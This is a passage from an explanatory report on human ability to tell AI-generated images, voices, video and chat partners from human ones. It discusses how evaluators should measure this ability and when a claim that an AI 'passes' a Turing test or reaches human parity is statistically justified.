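Participants in Yan and colleagues' study could barely tell undisclosed AI teammates from people. The results were similar in all three kinds of task: creative writing, an ethical dilemma and a survival exercise. Whether the AI was supportive or argumentative also made no difference. In groups of one AI and two humans, d′ was 0.017 for argumentative agents and −0.068 for supportive ones.

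Participants did rate the AI teammates as slightly less human than people, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. A scale can pick up faint impressions that a choice between "human" and "AI" would miss. But the researchers had told half the AI agents to be contrarian, which lowered people's trust in them, so participants may have been reacting to disagreeable teammates.

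These participants did not know during the chat that anyone would ask about AI, but Jones and Bergen's participants did, and they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human in most games. The evidence that people fail to recognize AI both with and without a warning is therefore strongest for conversation, although both experiments used short text chats between strangers.

### Why published figures differ so much

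The table lists the main results in a comparable form. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the overall percentages, which can understate the sensitivity of individual judges.

| Study | Material | AI items called AI | Genuine items called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Images, three generators | 76% | 26% | ≈1.35 | ≈0 |
| Roca and colleagues | Images, many generators | 63% | 40% | ≈0.6 | ≈0 |
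| Pavão | Images of people, hand-picked | 52% | 44% | ≈0.2 | ≈+0.05 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic AI voices | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | +0.38 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | +0.29 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 61% | 33% | ≈0.7 | ≈+0.1 |
| Müller and Choong | Speech, 138 systems | 71% | 36% | ≈0.9 | ≈−0.1 |
| Xue and colleagues | Video, everyday scenes | 62% | 37% | 0.66 | +0.02 |
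| *DF26* | Video, people talking | 53% | 24% | ≈0.8 | ≈+0.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | Group text chat | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | ≈+0.5 |

Much of the variation comes from which items a study tests. In *DF26*, the same participants judging the same real footage would have averaged 51 per cent across real and fake clips if all the fakes had come from the hardest LTX setting, and 76 per cent if they had all come from Grok Imagine, the easiest generator. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a similar range across nine generators, from 41 per cent of clips recognised as fake for Seedance 2.0 to 76 per cent for OmniWeaving. At the easier end, 80 people in *FakeParts* (2025) averaged 75.3 per cent on a video set that included obvious changes of style.

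Hand-picking makes a test harder but not necessarily unfair. Pavão points out that people who post AI portraits usually choose their best attempt. A hand-picked set is a reasonable guide to what a careful deceiver can achieve, though a poor one to a generator's average output. An experimenter could also lower the scores just by including more genuine photographs like the one of the helicopter.

Response time is harder to interpret. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick answers were little better than guesses, while slower answers were more accurate. In *DF26*, correct answers were faster, with a median of 6.5 seconds against 8.7 for wrong answers. People may spend longer on an item because they are examining it carefully or because they are stuck, so response times alone can't show whether looking longer helps. Better evidence comes from Kamali and colleagues,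 who varied the display time of images at random and found that it affected accuracy.

Practice with feedback seems to help in some media. When Müller and Choong told players the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15. Part of this rise may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 reached round 50. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers who received feedback stopped treating stereotyped features of style as sure signs of AI. But in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers, and Kalashnikova and colleagues found a negligible learning effect.

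Experimenters also decide how much evidence judges receive. Garbled lettering or waxy skin that would stand out on a monitor can go unnoticed in a small picture on a phone, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) examines the viewer's device as one factor. Most of the video studies removed the sound. Sound can strongly affect judgments, as *BabelFake* (2026) shows for LatentSync, a method that alters a video to fit an audio track. People took 67 per cent of LatentSync's videos for real when the audio was a genuine recording, but only 17 per cent when it was one of the synthetic voices. Experiments usually also leave out the caption, the account name and other reports of the event, which might give a fake away or make it more believable.

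### When nobody asks the question

Nearly all these judges knew that some items were AI-generated, had to give an answer, and had nothing else to do. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a picture for a second and never wonder where it came from. A measured d′ describes how well people separate AI from genuine material once they consider the question, but it does not measure how often they consider it.

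Suppose one viewer in ten wonders whether an AI video is real, and those viewers do as well as Xue and colleagues' participants, who caught 61.5 per cent of the AI clips. Only about six viewers in a hundred would then catch it. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real share would be higher for a shocking political clip than for a clip of a cat playing. A large change in people's ability to detect AI video may therefore matter less than a small change in how often they become suspicious.

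A second experiment by Barrington and colleagues comes closest to an everyday test among the voice studies. They played 304 listeners two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely said so for two similar-sounding real people. Unlike the victim of a telephone scam, these listeners were concentrating on comparing voices.

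Even researchers who study what people do with AI content tend to ask about its origin first. Xue and colleagues asked participants to classify each video and then say how likely they were to share it, and they acknowledge that the first question may have influenced answers to the second. Outside the laboratory, people may share a clip without forming any view of its source, so laboratory accuracy may overstate how often they notice a fake at first sight. It may also understate how often they eventually find out, because they can check in ways that participants cannot, such as calling a relative back, searching for the original picture or waiting to see whether a newspaper reports the event.

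## Who is the typical human?

Accuracy varies widely between people, which an average does not show. In South Korea, Kim and colleagues ran an online test, in Korean and English, in which 1,667 adults each judged whether 20 portraits were real or AI-generated. Half were photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Participants were right 85 per cent of the time overall, but older people were much less accurate.

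| Age | Participants | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The criterion was close to zero at every age, so the decline is in sensitivity. Older participants made more mistakes about both photographs and AI portraits.

The overall accuracy of 85 per cent is higher than in most experiments. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the task was narrow, with one face at a time from a curated set. Participants also had four practice portraits with feedback. The only reward was a score and a joke title, so the test probably attracted people interested in AI. The differences between age groups are more informative than the overall level, although people in their sixties who volunteer for an online AI test may not be typical of their age group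 either.

Suppose that half of an audience is in its twenties and half in its sixties. The audience's average accuracy is 77 per cent, but the younger people get about one portrait in nine wrong and the older people about one in three, so the older people make three-quarters of the mistakes. If a generator passed whenever accuracy fell below 70 per cent, this one would pass with the older half but fail with the younger half and with the audience as a whole.

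Age may not be the only cause of the decline. According to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, an earlier analysis of the same test, accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points over forty years of age among people using phones, but by only about 9 points among people using computers. Small screens may account for part of the decline, but people chose their own device and few older participants used a computer. Among phone users in their sixties, women also scored 16 points lower than men, although men and women did about equally well overall.

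The test also cannot show whether people get worse at this as they age or whether people born earlier have seen less AI imagery. Participants who reported more exposure to AI were more accurate, but exposure statistically explained only about a twentieth of the decline in accuracy with age on phones.

### Experience, talent and profession

Experience makes a much larger difference with text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used chatbots for writing. Without being trained or told which answers were right, they caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and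 mislabelled only about 4 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2.

Nine people are too few to estimate how common this skill is. But after one frequent user scored almost perfectly, the researchers predicted that others with a similar background would too. They recruited four more people, and all four did similarly well.

Skill at detecting AI text may not carry over to a new model. One of the five experts caught 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but only 17 per cent of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers prompted o1-Pro to make its text sound more human, the expert caught none of the articles. Russell and colleagues say the expert relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing.

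Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are only slightly better than others at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. They make up 1 to 2 per cent of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated control participants. In *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, Dolan (2026) reports that the super-recognisers were right 57.3 per cent of the time and the controls 50.7 per cent. All 200 faces were White, and the researchers had removed AI faces with obvious flaws.

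Super-recognisers outscored controls by 0.55 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen control only about 65 per cent of the time. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) confirms that some controls outscored super-recognisers. Their advantage also depends on who counts as ordinary. Dunn and colleagues' controls were better than average with faces, and the super-recognisers' lead over a more typical sample was about twice as large, at 15 per cent.

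In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), untrained super-recognisers performed at about chance on faces from a newer generator, StyleGAN3, with a d′ of 0.02, while two control groups scored about −0.5. A negative d′ means that the controls labelled real faces as AI more often than they did AI faces. A researcher who tested only super-recognisers would conclude that people cannot tell these faces apart, and would miss that the controls responded to a difference but misread it.

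Professionals can do better with material they know well. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 86 per cent of real X-rays and 74 per cent of synthetic ones, a d′ of about 1.7. These figures do not show how much of their success came from medical training, because the generator may have left flaws that a lay person could see.

### Hearing, language and culture

A person's senses determine which clues they can use. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, showed 80 people 30 video clips each. Of these people, 49 were deaf, hard of hearing or users of cochlear implants. This group was right 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.0 per cent for hearing participants. Most of the gap came from false alarms, as the group called 30 per cent of genuine clips fake, compared with 11 per cent for hearing participants.

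When only the sound was fake, hearing and hard-of-hearing participants both caught 90 per cent of the fakes, people with cochlear implants caught 79 per cent, and deaf participants caught 41 per cent. The deaf participants called genuine clips fake about as often, so they could not tell fake clips from genuine ones. When both sound and picture were fake, accuracy was between 84 and 87 per cent across the groups. Each group had only 15 to 31 members, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 90 and 41 per cent is too large to dismiss. A single average for audio fakes would be far off for both hearing and deaf people.

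Judges of text and conversation also need to share a language with the people they are judging. Kabbach imagines a Turing test in which the human and the machine write in English but the interrogators don't know English. The interrogators can only guess, so they are right about half the time, and any machine passes, even if it writes nonsense.

Cultural differences can cause a milder version of this problem. Kabbach quotes an online discussion about how to catch a machine, where one user suggested making a casual reference to September 11th. Another objected that 70 per cent of the world's population would not get the reference. That figure is a guess, but a judge who used this test would mistake many people for machines because of where they came from.

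### Are people who are good with faces good with voices?

Even one person's ability to detect AI-generated content can vary between media. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people to judge whether each of 40 faces and 40 voices was AI-generated. Half of each set was. The voices came from Lavan and colleagues' set of voice clones and recordings of the people they imitated. Participants correctly classified 65 per cent of the faces (d′ = 0.85) and 54 per cent of the voices (d′ = 0.20). Scores on faces explained 2 per cent of the variation in scores on voices, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = .053).

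This is weaker evidence for separate skills than it appears, because each person heard only 20 real and 20 cloned voices. With that few, luck alone would give people's voice scores (d′) a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed value was 0.45. Most of the variation in voice scores was therefore probably luck, which no test of faces could predict. Ivory and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link between the two skills.

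There is no good evidence that a person's result in one medium reliably predicts their result in another. A jury that is typical at judging faces may not be typical at judging voices, so researchers who want to make a claim about both need to test people on each.

### Do people know how good they are?

Researchers cannot reliably find skilled judges by asking people how confident they are. Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 3.74 out of 5 for faces and 3.79 for voices, although they were much less accurate with voices. People who felt confident about faces generally felt confident about voices too, so the ratings seem to reflect temperament more than skill.

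In the portrait test, more confident people were more accurate, with a moderate correlation of 0.38. Miller, Steward and colleagues found the opposite in *AI Hyperrealism*, where the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Their participants judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did real human faces, so a strong impression that a face was human was a poor guide. This may be why confident people did badly. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were hardly better than chance, but they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39.

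People also seem to be poor at judging which of their own answers are right. Ivory and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and 1 means that it does so perfectly. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. On this evidence, someone who feels certain that a voice on the telephone is real has little reason to trust that feeling. Dolan reports that in Dunn and colleagues' experiment, confident answers were more likely to be correct among super-recognisers but not among controls.

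### What "typical" can mean

An evaluator who tests people of such different abilities has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose 100 people judge pictures, half of which are AI-generated. Eighty people see no difference and guess, while the other twenty judge both kinds correctly 90 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mean judge | 58% |
| Accuracy of the median judge | 50% |
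| Share of people who take an average fake for real | 42% |
| Accuracy of the best tenth | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, if errors are independent | about 95% |

The generator passes with the median judge, who scores exactly at chance, but fails badly with the best tenth of judges. All five figures are correct, so a developer could truthfully report the median and a critic the best tenth.

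The median is the score of the person in the middle, so it doesn't reflect how good the better judges are. The mean includes everyone's scores, but in this group it is 58 per cent, which nobody scores. In the portrait test, the median was 90 per cent, but a minority with much lower scores pulled the mean down to 85 per cent.

The share of people fooled is useful for estimating how many viewers will believe a fake, but it changes with response bias. It would drop from 42 to 2 per cent if the eighty guessers called everything AI.

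The accuracy of the best tenth of people matters if skilled people can warn everyone else. But a researcher has to choose them with one test and measure their accuracy with another, because some people do well by luck. If 100 people guessed on a test of 20 pictures, the top ten would average about 69 per cent. On a second test, they would probably average about 50 per cent.

### When a vote helps

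A majority vote can be much more accurate than its individual voters. Suppose 25 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. On average, 15 of them are right about a picture, and a majority needs only 13. The majority is right roughly 85 per cent of the time. With 101 judges, it would be right roughly 98 per cent of the time.

This works because different judges make mistakes about different pictures. If they all rely on the same misleading clue, their mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on half the pictures, but only 40 per cent of the time on the other half, which contain the misleading clue. Each judge still averages 60 per cent. But the majority is now almost always right on the easy pictures and right only 15 per cent of the time on the deceptive ones. Its overall accuracy is about 58 per cent, slightly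 lower than a single judge's. Adding more judges would bring it closer to 50 per cent.

Voting has helped some groups greatly. The radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* reached 96.7 per cent accuracy by voting. Russell and colleagues' five experts, voting together, misclassified only one of 300 articles. They caught all 30 articles that o1-Pro had tried to make sound human, even though one of the five had missed all 30. A panel's strong result can therefore hide one member's complete failure.

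The evidence for faces is less clear. Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised their accuracy, but combining those of eight controls did not. The controls may have made the same errors, since they tended to assume that older-looking faces were real. They also had little skill to combine. Even with independent errors, a vote among eight people who are each right 50.7 per cent of the time would be right less than 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for eight super-recognisers who are each right 57.3 per cent of the time.

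A vote can show that the members of a group have enough information between them to identify a fake, but it doesn't show how well each would do individually. Someone who receives a call from a cloned voice usually has to decide alone.

### Turing's average interrogator

Kabbach reads Turing's "average interrogator" as a mathematical abstraction, not just an ordinary person with no special knowledge of machines. He bases this reading on Turing's proposal to use a number of interrogators and compile statistics, and on Turing's 1952 version of the test, which had a jury. Each juror has her own idea of how people normally behave, and averaging many verdicts reduces the influence of any one juror's experience.

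Kabbach traces this method to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer and statistician. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of the same object because each measurement contained some error. Quetelet applied this averaging to people, treating differences between individuals as errors around a true value.

The comparison works less well for judges of AI output. A star has a single position, and averaging more measurements gets closer to it. But the people in their twenties and sixties who judged the portraits differed in how well they could see, so their average of 77 per cent was not an estimate of one true human accuracy. Testing more people with the same mix of ages would make that average more precise, but it would still depend on the mix.

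Who counts as the average interrogator depends on who is in the sample. Turing required only that jurors not be experts about machines. Psychologists recruit many of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Kabbach warns that a jury recruited this way may mistake the habits of one community for human behaviour in general. The experiments on AI output used samples that were narrow in other ways. About 78 per cent of the people in the portrait test were under 40. Ivory and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 30 who reported no hearing difficulties, and all of Russell and colleagues' readers were native speakers of English.

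An average can still be the right measure if the researcher says whom it covers. If a fake reaches a million people, the average rate at which they are fooled predicts how many will believe it, even if some are much better at spotting fakes than others. Researchers can also correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups with too few members. If all five age groups in the portrait test counted equally, average accuracy would be 79 per cent instead of 85. The alternatives also have problems. One person's score on 20 pictures depends heavily on luck. A threshold based on the least perceptive people would pass almost everything, and one based on the most perceptive would pass almost nothing. Legislators face the same choice when they write rules about an average person or a foreseeable audience.

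An average is less useful when a deceiver can choose the victim. In the portrait test, people in their sixties had more than twice the overall error rate, which benefits a fraudster who targets them. Pasternak and colleagues point out that someone trying to deceive a deaf person could concentrate on the mouth movements without obtaining a good voice sample. To assess these risks, an evaluator needs separate results for the groups that fraudsters are likely to target.

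## What must an evaluation show before it can say that an AI passes?

An evaluation should pass an AI only if the AI would have failed had people been able to tell it from a human. Many published passes do not meet this standard, because the researchers looked for a statistically significant difference and did not find one, which can also happen when there are too few judges or the judges are not paying attention.

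### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

The best-known pass comes from the experiment in which people chatted with a human and a language model at the same time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant was the interrogator in four rounds and the human witness in four others. The human and the AI both tried to persuade the interrogator that they were human, and after at most five minutes the interrogator had to decide which one was. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

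In a later study, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games that each lasted exactly 15 minutes and contained nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | – |
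| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | – |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |

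The persona prompt instructed the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the models were still told that they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to seem human. Adding it raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36 to 73 per cent, so the pass is a result for the model and its prompt together. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI.

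The study included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators could tell any program from a person. If they had picked at random, they would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half its games, but they picked it in far fewer. The check is weaker at detecting guessing in only some games. If all of ELIZA's wins in the five-minute games came from random guesses, interrogators must have guessed in about 47 per cent of its games, since half of all guesses are right. With that much guessing, a system that attentive interrogators picked 40 per cent of the time would win about 45 per cent of its games. Interrogators probably guessed less often than that, because many said they picked ELIZA for seeming too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

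ELIZA is also so unlike a person that identifying it as a machine doesn't prove interrogators could notice a subtle difference. The models without a persona are a harder check. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 50 of 141 games, clearly fewer than half, so the test could detect a difference of that size.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose ten judges each play one game, and eight correctly pick the human. Judges who were guessing would do at least this well about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. An evaluator who passes every system that judges do not identify significantly better than chance would therefore pass this system, even though eight of the ten judges identified it. Under this rule, a developer can improve a system's chances of passing by testing it with fewer judges.

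Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis has this form, and they acknowledge the problem. It hardly matters for GPT-4.5 with a persona, which won significantly more than half its games in both groups, but it matters a great deal for LLaMa with a persona, which won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the result is compatible both with students picking LLaMa slightly more often than the human and with students correctly picking the human nearly two times in three.

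Suppose an AI counts as indistinguishable from humans when its win rate is not significantly below half. GPT-4.5 without a persona then met that standard with Prolific participants, winning 32 of 76 games, although undergraduates easily identified it as the AI.

A recent Finnish test relies even more heavily on a null result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, judges questioned a human and the model and compared their answers. Their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

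With so few games, the interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from about 32 to 63 per cent. If Finnish judges could identify the human 65 per cent of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect this ability about half the time. The result is good evidence against the prediction that Finns would easily spot the model, but weak evidence that they cannot tell it from a person.

The judges' reasons also suggest that they noticed differences. In 23 exchanges, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only 2 because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. When they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, they were right somewhat more often than wrong. Average accuracy can therefore be near chance because misleading clues offset useful ones.

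### How to show that a difference is small

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the real difference lies within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to a different comparison, between a language model and a smaller version of it, and commits in advance not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

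The usual method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With a margin of five percentage points around 50 per cent, the system passes only if one test rules out that judges are right 55 per cent of the time or more, and the other rules out that they are right 45 per cent of the time or less. This means the 90 per cent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy must lie entirely between 45 and 55 per cent.

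The number of judgments this requires, n, depends on the margin, m:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / m²

A result must fall at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit to satisfy a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 1.282 gives each test a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if judges are guessing, so both succeed about 80 per cent of the time, a common target for statistical power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

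| Margin around 50% | Independent judgments needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | about 3,430 |
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 10 points | about 215 |
| 15 points | about 95 |

These figures assume that true accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. If it is 52 per cent, a five-point margin requires about 1,700 judgments. The figures also assume that the judgments are independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 860 answers from 43 people provide less information than 860 answers from 860 people. Jones and Bergen largely avoided this problem in their five-minute games because no interrogator met the same model and persona more than once, although the same human witnesses appeared in several games.

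A difference of five points matters for some purposes. A majority vote among 101 independent judges who are each right 55 per cent of the time would be right about 84 per cent of the time. An evaluator therefore has to justify the margin by how the result will be used, and do so before seeing the data, because almost any system passes if the margin is wide enough.

An evaluation can also report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of language models' reports about themselves. By this method, LLaMa's result with undergraduates shows equivalence only within about 12.5 points. The Finnish result shows it within about 15 points, if an undecided verdict counts as half right. The method also helps with very large samples. That study has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a trivial departure from chance statistically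 significant.

### Equal to a human, or at least as convincing?

A system that interrogators pick as the human 73 per cent of the time will not pass an equivalence test around 50 per cent. It can pass a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the system do no worse than a human by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes the same choice for language models that replace human annotators: a model that outperforms people should pass a non-inferiority test but may rightly fail an equivalence test.

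The table applies three standards to the published counts, with a margin of five points for the last two.

| AI witness and judges | Not significantly below 50% | Shown to win more than 45% | Shown to win between 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, both groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific, 5 or 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
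| LLaMa with persona, undergraduates | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMa without persona, Prolific | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finnish judges | Yes | No | No |
| ELIZA, all groups | No | No | No |

Several systems have therefore shown that they are at least about as convincing as the people they competed with, and the evidence for GPT-4.5 is especially strong. None has shown that interrogators pick it over a human about half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 too often to meet that standard, and LLaMa's 108 games with undergraduates are too few to show whether it does.

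### Choices that can change the verdict

The same system can pass with one group of judges and not with another. LLaMa with a persona won 56 per cent of its games overall, but it won 65 per cent with Prolific participants and 45 per cent with undergraduates, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

AI judges can't always replace human judges, even though they are cheaper. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, people classified 73 per cent of dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45 per cent. Several of the models labelled most dialogues as human, so an evaluator who relied on them would have passed systems that people could identify as AI. The result depends on the task, and the best image models are now better than young adults at spotting AI portraits.

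Time limits are more controversial. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues argue that limits of five or even fifteen minutes may explain why models pass. They had interrogators in New Zealand talk to a person and GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit. Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average and identified the model in 36 of 37 games. The team also ran Turing's original game, in which interrogators try to tell a man from a woman, and interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games.

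The longer games may not be the reason GPT-4-Turbo failed. It is an older model, and it was prompted to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy, but interrogators made only one mistake against the model, so there was little variation in accuracy for length to explain.

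Jones and Bergen's LLaMa results offer a cleaner comparison of test lengths, because the model and persona stayed the same. LLaMa's win rate with Prolific participants was 65 per cent in five-minute tests and 56 per cent in fifteen-minute tests. The drop could be chance, but the samples are too small to rule out an effect of time. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, yet judges asked only about five questions on average. The number of exchanges may therefore measure a test's difficulty better than the number of minutes.

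The test format can also affect how often judges are right. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), judges who faced a model without special prompting were right in 28 of 41 simple tests (68 per cent) and 27 of 29 enhanced tests (93 per cent).

The human witnesses' effort matters as much as the judges'. A bored witness who types one-word answers makes the AI look better by comparison. In "Human or Not?", an online game that Temtsin and colleagues describe, some people pretended to be chatbots to mislead their partners. Jones and Bergen's witnesses had the goal of seeming human, but they had no persona to play. The researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, like the model, had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

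Evaluators also have to decide how to count unsure judges. Segersven and Henttonen made judges choose, then recoded choices with the lowest confidence rating as undecided. Over all 178 exchanges, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times. Counting undecided answers as failures gives an accuracy of 37 per cent, while leaving them out gives 49 per cent.

The Finnish score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all answers, including undecided ones. Undecided answers therefore pull the score towards zero, the value for guessing. If 30 judges are right, 10 are wrong and 60 are undecided, three-quarters of those who decided are right, but the score is 0.2. It would be the same if all 100 had decided and 60 had been right.

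Finally, someone chooses which system and outputs the judges see. Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts and seven models, then used the best performers in the main experiment. Luck could have inflated the best performers' first-round scores, just as it inflates the scores of judges chosen for doing well on a single test. If 35 combinations of prompt and model each had a true win rate of 50 per cent and played 20 games, the best would typically win more than 70 per cent. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by testing the chosen combinations in new games.

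### Earlier claims of human parity

Machine translation went through a similar dispute. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached the level of professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 for how accurately it conveyed the original. The workers were not asked to guess who had written the translation, so they could score a machine's sentence as highly as a human's and still recognise it as a machine's.

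In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) gave the same translations to professional translators, who chose the more accurate of two versions. For isolated sentences, the translators preferred the machine version 49.5 per cent of the time and the human version 41.4 per cent, with the rest tied. The difference was not statistically significant. For whole news articles, they preferred the human version by 52 per cent to 37 per cent, which was significant.

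Some mistakes are obvious in context but not in a single sentence. In one article, the machine gave the same festival two different names in consecutive sentences, calling it the "Python Cultural Festival" the second time. A rater who saw only one of the sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency.

The choice of raters also mattered. In a separate ranking experiment, professional translators rated the human translations significantly above the machine's, while researchers in language technology did not. Half of the Chinese texts in the original evaluation had been translated from English, and translated texts tend to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words of some translations to check that raters were reading carefully, and replaced a rater who did poorly on these. Their results apply to a system from 2018 and do not describe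 current translation quality, but they show that an accepted evaluation method had failed to detect a difference that professionals could see.

Speech researchers made comparable claims. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) treats synthetic speech as human quality if listeners' average preference between it and human speech is close to zero and a test for a difference gives a p-value above 0.05. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed parity for a Microsoft system that imitates a voice from a short sample. Twenty people compared its speech with real recordings in 40 test cases, on a scale from −3 to +3. The system's average score was +0.033, a tiny advantage that the paper reports without a margin of error. Generating each sentence five times and choosing the best version improved the system's results on automatic measures, roughly halving its word error rate in one setting.

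Listeners may prefer a synthetic voice to a real one without believing that it is human. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners whether individual clips came from a person or a machine. StyleTTS2, a freely available system, had beaten real recordings in an earlier preference test, but listeners took its speech for human only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for real recordings. Another system, XTTS, scored slightly higher than real speech for quality, but listeners took its clips for human only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real clips.

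Two commercial systems did much better. Listeners judged 71.5 per cent of PlayHT's clips and 69.9 per cent of ElevenLabs' clips to be human, compared with 70.7 per cent of real recordings. If the ratings are independent, these figures support equivalence within about six percentage points, which is stronger evidence than the LLaMa or Finnish result. But the comparison used only two voices, so it does not establish that these systems can imitate everyone equally well.

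Varadhan and colleagues also warn that some standard collections of recorded human speech contain monotonous reading that listeners often mistake for synthetic speech. A developer who uses them as the human standard makes the test easier for the machine to pass.

### What should happen after a pass?

Neither Jones and Bergen nor Segersven and Henttonen attached a consequence to passing, such as a delay in releasing the model or a new safeguard. In Microsoft's VALL-E 2 paper, Chen and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification, and they say that Microsoft has no plans to put it in a product. They do not attribute that decision to the listeners' scores or name a score that would have changed it.

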